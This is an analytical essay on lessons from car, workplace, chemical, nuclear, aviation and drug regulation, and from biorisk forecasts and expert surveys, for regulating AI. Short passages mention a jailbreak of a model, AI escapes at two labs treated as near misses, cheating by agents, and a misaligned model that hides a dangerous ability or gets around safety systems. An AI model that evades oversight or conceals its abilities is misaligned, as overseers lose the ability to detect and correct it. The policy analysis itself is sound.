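On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA the next day and out of a follow-up report. In a video call, Cruise employees tried to show officials footage of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA requested the full video and discovered the omission by watching it.

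On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver. The DMV had found that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Fortune (2024) reported. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, small sums for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could no longer run its main business in San Francisco. General Motors eventually gave up on the service.

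The DMV could act within weeks because it did not have to persuade a court that another crash was imminent. Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the US government would have to persuade a court that harm was imminent. But an official with only Cruise's written reports would not have known that the car had dragged the pedestrian. American state laws on AI also rely on developers to describe their own incidents. A right to demand the original records, such as the transcripts of an agent's actions, might therefore be more useful than a larger fine.

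Officials can also narrow a permit instead of suspending it. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on freeways, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November three cars entered another closed section of freeway. The DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways but let it keep driving on other roads (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone and no cars collided, so the DMV acted before anyone was harmed. The company also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An AI regulator with a similar power could switch off one dangerous ability and leave the rest of a model available.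 That would have been a more proportionate response to the Fable 5 jailbreak than withdrawing the model completely.

Waymo's recalls are also a reason to check whether a promised fix works. In late 2025 the company updated its software to stop cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry and said most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Officials could tell the problem remained because the cars kept making the same mistake.

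### Random inspections

It is usually hard to measure whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces. A simple comparison could therefore make inspections appear to cause injuries. California's workplace safety regulator made a better test possible by randomly choosing some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries, measured by workers' compensation claims, fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales. They could have missed a small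 effect, but the study is good evidence that inspections don't put many firms out of business.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to the foundation Arnold Ventures. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They also calculated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries if it had chosen workplaces using better predictions of where inspections would help.

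These are some of the best studies of any safety rule, because inspections were assigned at random. But the inspectors had detailed standards to enforce and knew what a dangerous machine looked like. An AI inspector would have less detailed standards and know less about how to recognize a dangerous system. The studies also measured common injuries, and an inspection that prevents falls and cuts may do little to prevent an explosion.

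### Self-regulation with and without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other dangers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

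King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. Members mostly judged their own compliance, so a company with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's good name and change very little. However, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents. Accidents are more relevant to catastrophic AI risk than routine pollution is, so Responsible Care may have failed less completely than its reputation suggests.

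The nuclear industry built a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The companies operating American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, spend weeks examining each plant about every two years and then grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer charges more for plants with poor grades.

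| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | Mostly the members themselves | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants |
| Result of doing badly | Little or no penalty | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives; higher premiums |
| Regulator behind it | Environmental regulators did not enforce the codes | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a company or shut its plant |
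| Evidence | Emissions fell no faster than at other companies, but one study found fewer accidents | Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, but there is no comparison group |

Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named after the industry's main reason for cooperating. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in the others' safety. But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives left.

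The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but government rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare. It is also hard to say whether the inspections, the premiums or the threat of a government shutdown mattered most.

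AI companies share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster could bring down the whole industry. But their industry body has no inspectors, and they have much more to lose than the nuclear operators did by letting a rival's staff inspect them. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a company from another state could not use what its visiting engineers learned to take their customers. An AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who did not work for competitors, and it would still need a regulator to deal with a company that ignored the inspectors.

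### The 737 MAX and checking by the manufacturer

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the plane was pitched too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading from that sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

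The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of a manufacturer do much of the checking needed to certify a plane. They act on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX found that some of these employees at Boeing knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the FAA. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and considered the result catastrophic.

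Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. They had little reason to look closely at the software because Boeing had presented it as a minor addition to existing systems. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did this checking reported possible undue pressure.

The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

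Despite these failures, delegation is not always dangerous. The FAA had long relied on manufacturers' employees, and from February 2009 to April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline. Delegation is much riskier when officials depend on the company to tell them which parts of a product deserve attention, as an AI regulator often would. A government would need enough experts of its own to choose some tests and repeat others before it let developers or their auditors do most of the checking.

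### What safety rules save and what they cost

The largest estimate of the benefits of car-safety technology comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* by Charles Kahane (2015), a statistician at NHTSA. He calculated that equipment such as seat belts, airbags and better brakes saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts saved more than half of them. Regulation does not account for all of the lives saved, because manufacturers fitted some of the equipment before the law required it, and belts save people only if they wear them.

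In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded from American accident data that car safety rules had not reduced total deaths, because fewer deaths among people in cars came with more deaths among pedestrians and others outside them. He suggested that people drive less carefully when they feel safer. Most later evidence has been more favorable to the rules. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied state seat-belt laws and found that the laws reduced deaths, with no sign that drivers became more reckless.

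Peltzman's idea may apply better to AI companies than to drivers. If a new classifier halves the chance of disaster from each risky release, and the company makes twice as many risky releases in response, the total risk stays about the same. Companies use their safeguards to justify releasing more capable models, so a regulator would have to assess the total risk as well as the quality of each safeguard.

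Peltzman criticized drug regulation for delaying good drugs. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress began requiring companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half. He argued that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Officials may not notice this loss, because patients who die waiting for a better drug may never have heard of it and so can't complain, unlike patients harmed by an approved drug.

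However, the United States had largely avoided thalidomide under the older law, which required evidence only of safety. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug because she thought the evidence was inadequate. Peltzman criticised the requirement to prove that drugs work, and the main AI proposals do not require developers to prove that their models are useful. His argument is a stronger objection to long waits for safety tests.

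A regulator can review products faster by hiring more people. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund additional reviewers at the FDA. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while additional unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000. If governments require AI models to be tested before release, the number of qualified testers could matter as much as the wording of the law.

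### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of these industries became safer by learning from frequent accidents. A car company that sees 40 crashes a month from the same fault can tell within a few months whether a repair has halved them. If a fault causes one catastrophe every ten years, the same check would take decades. Frontier AI also changes too quickly to build up a long record. INPO can inspect the same reactor every two years for half a century, but an AI company may replace its best model several times between inspections that far apart.

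The rate of small accidents can also be a misleading guide to the risk of large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly treated falling injury rates as a sign that it had the risk of fires and explosions under control. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took a drop in minor cheating by its agents as proof that it was unlikely to lose control of them.

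Nuclear engineers can partly make up for having few disasters to study by estimating how often each pump, valve and operator fails, then working out which combinations would cause a meltdown. They know how often pumps fail because they have observed thousands of them. AI companies have measured how often some safeguards fail, but those rates can change with the next model or jailbreak. Unlike a faulty pump, a misaligned agent might also try to get around the other safety systems.

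Near misses are probably the most useful substitute. Aviation investigators study them as well as crashes, and the US National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, so it can freely criticise both the regulator and the airlines. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic were near misses, but the companies controlled most of the evidence. An independent board with the power to demand that evidence could look for the same weakness at other companies before it caused a disaster. This would help only with failures that give some warning, and a model that hid a dangerous ability until it could do great harm might not give any.

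## Forecasts and surveys of experts and the public

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that guardrails have prevented, so some researchers ask well-informed people to estimate how much difference a guardrail would make. In other surveys, researchers ask experts to rank guardrails or ask the public whether it wants more of them.

### A forecast of pandemic risk

The most detailed estimate concerns epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included biologists from leading laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and more than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

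Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

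To estimate what guardrails might achieve, the researchers described a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that world at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had strong protection against jailbreaks and sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA were legally required to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

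The institute's list of key findings mentions only jailbreaks, but the scenario's measure for AI models also required frontier models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download their weights. Today, the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. The 0.4% estimate therefore assumes much tighter control than exists now, and is little evidence of what today's safeguards achieve.

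### From percentages to deaths

The expected deaths per year are the yearly chance of an epidemic multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The study's definition sets only a minimum of 100,000 deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses an average of about 2.5 million deaths for an engineered epidemic that takes off, with a plausible range from 100,000 to 10 million.

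| Scenario | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year at 100,000 per epidemic | At 2.5 million | At 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular AI ability assumed | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 | 150,000 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 | 125,000 |
| The same, with both measures | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

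The two measures would save 850 lives a year if the average epidemic is the minimum size, and 85,000 if it kills 10 million people. The rare, very large epidemics matter most. If nine in ten epidemics killed 100,000 people each and the tenth killed 10 million, the tenth would account for more than 90% of the deaths.

The probabilities are just as uncertain. When the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Even for an event of the minimum size, expected deaths would range from 5 a year at 0.005% to 1,000 a year at 1%.

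Medians can also make expected deaths look too low, because they don't depend on how high the highest answers are. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Expected deaths calculated from the mean would be about three times as high as those calculated from the median.

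### Abilities that arrived early

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a 1.5% risk for 2028. Yet the 77 forecasters, whom the institute surveyed after o3's result, still gave a median of 0.3%, even though they were asked about a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two panels were different. But people may raise their estimates more for an ability they are asked to imagine than for one that already exists. If so, the estimated benefit of safeguards could also be too high, since the experts were imagining those too.

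The later survey also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. This time the forecasters overestimated how well the AI group would do. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group to finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell to 0.2%.

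### An estimate built from parts

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, broke the problem into steps instead of asking for one overall number. He considered only individuals or tiny groups who engineer a virus. He estimated how many people have the money and education to attempt it, how many of them could succeed in a laboratory without being stopped, how many would want to, and how often a release would become an epidemic.

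In his model, about 89,000 people could do it without advanced AI. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza, and also helped attackers plan, that number would rise to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk would grow about sevenfold while the number of capable people grew elevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try.

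In the model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, with nothing else changed, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would attempt an attack, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. A safeguard that blocks laboratory advice would therefore prevent many more expected deaths if AI is also making such attacks more attractive. However, Righetti considers the number of people who would attempt an attack one of the least well-supported figures in the model.

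Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to his, at 0.1% without advanced AI and 0.6% with it, but they had read his reasoning first, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Some individual ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew at every step, with the reviewers' typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

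### Which measures experts prefer

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce risk in four areas: critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination.

| Measure | Experts who agreed, from the lowest area to the highest |
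|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside limits that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

When the experts chose the ten measures they would combine, almost two-thirds included third-party audits.

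The researchers invited 303 people, chosen for their publications, professional roles and reputation, and 76 replied. Of those 76, 80% came from academia and non-profits and only 8% from industry, so few of the answers came from people who would have to carry out the measures. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.

A more serious limitation is that Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that capable officials supervised them. This is sensible for comparing ideas, but it excludes most of the problems that audits and incident reports have had in practice. The ratings also show how many experts think a measure works, but not how well they think it works. A measure that everyone thinks would cut the risk by 1% would rank above one that 60% of experts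 think would cut it by half.

The nearest successor, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

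The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions. With "pragmatic mitigations", that number fell to five, including dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts expected guardrails to help but to leave a great deal of risk. They compared two whole scenarios, so their estimates do not rank individual measures as the 2024 survey did.

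These numbers are so high that they should be read with caution. Even with the mitigations, each of the 24 risks stayed above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be more than 70%. They are not independent, since an AI-designed pathogen could count under two headings. A purely financial loss would also qualify as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

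### What the public wants

American polls from autumn 2026 show wide support for regulating AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025 and stood at 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of adults in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

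The answers depend partly on the choices offered. In a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). But Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate it. Many people could hold both views, and the appealing word "bipartisan" may have raised support in the Harris poll. Other questions combine several issues. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes majority support for regulating both AI and data centres, but people may dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to catastrophes.

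Public support can help a law pass and survive, and it may persuade legislators to pay for inspectors, but it is not evidence that the law would prevent a catastrophe. Someone worried about losing a job and someone worried about engineered viruses might both ask for "more regulation", and neither answer helps an official decide how strict a jailbreak test should be.

### How far to trust expert judgement

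Forecasters normally earn trust by being right many times, which is impossible with events this rare. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will look equally good. By the rule of three, ruling out a constant rate of 1.5% a year would take about 200 years without an epidemic. The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better than the virologists did, but that was one result from small groups.

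Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same research and can make the same mistake. Experts and superforecasters both expected the virology result around 2030, so consulting both groups gave no warning that it was imminent. The groups differ on other questions. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than specialists did.

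Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% for extinction or a similar disaster, ten times the figure from AI researchers, although the wording and the year also differed. People who accept an invitation to forecast AI catastrophes may also be more worried than colleagues who decline.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that judging whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. A survey can collect opinions about both but cannot supply either.

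The usual reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. A government that rejects a DNA screening law has in effect judged its benefits too small, whether or not it estimated them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on the tournament's forecasts for this reason, calling them "probably the best that currently exist" while acknowledging how much the forecasters disagreed.

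A rough estimate can be enough to justify a cheap measure. Righetti values each death avoided at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice. At the minimum epidemic size, the 850 lives saved each year would be worth about $7.4 billion. If the two measures cost $1 billion a year, they would be worthwhile even if the experts had overestimated their effect sevenfold.

But if the measures cost $50 billion a year because businesses and scientists could no longer use open frontier models, they would be worthwhile only if the average epidemic killed at least about 670,000 people. The forecasters were not asked whether it would. DNA screening probably costs much less than restricting open models, so a government could adopt it without settling the argument about those models.
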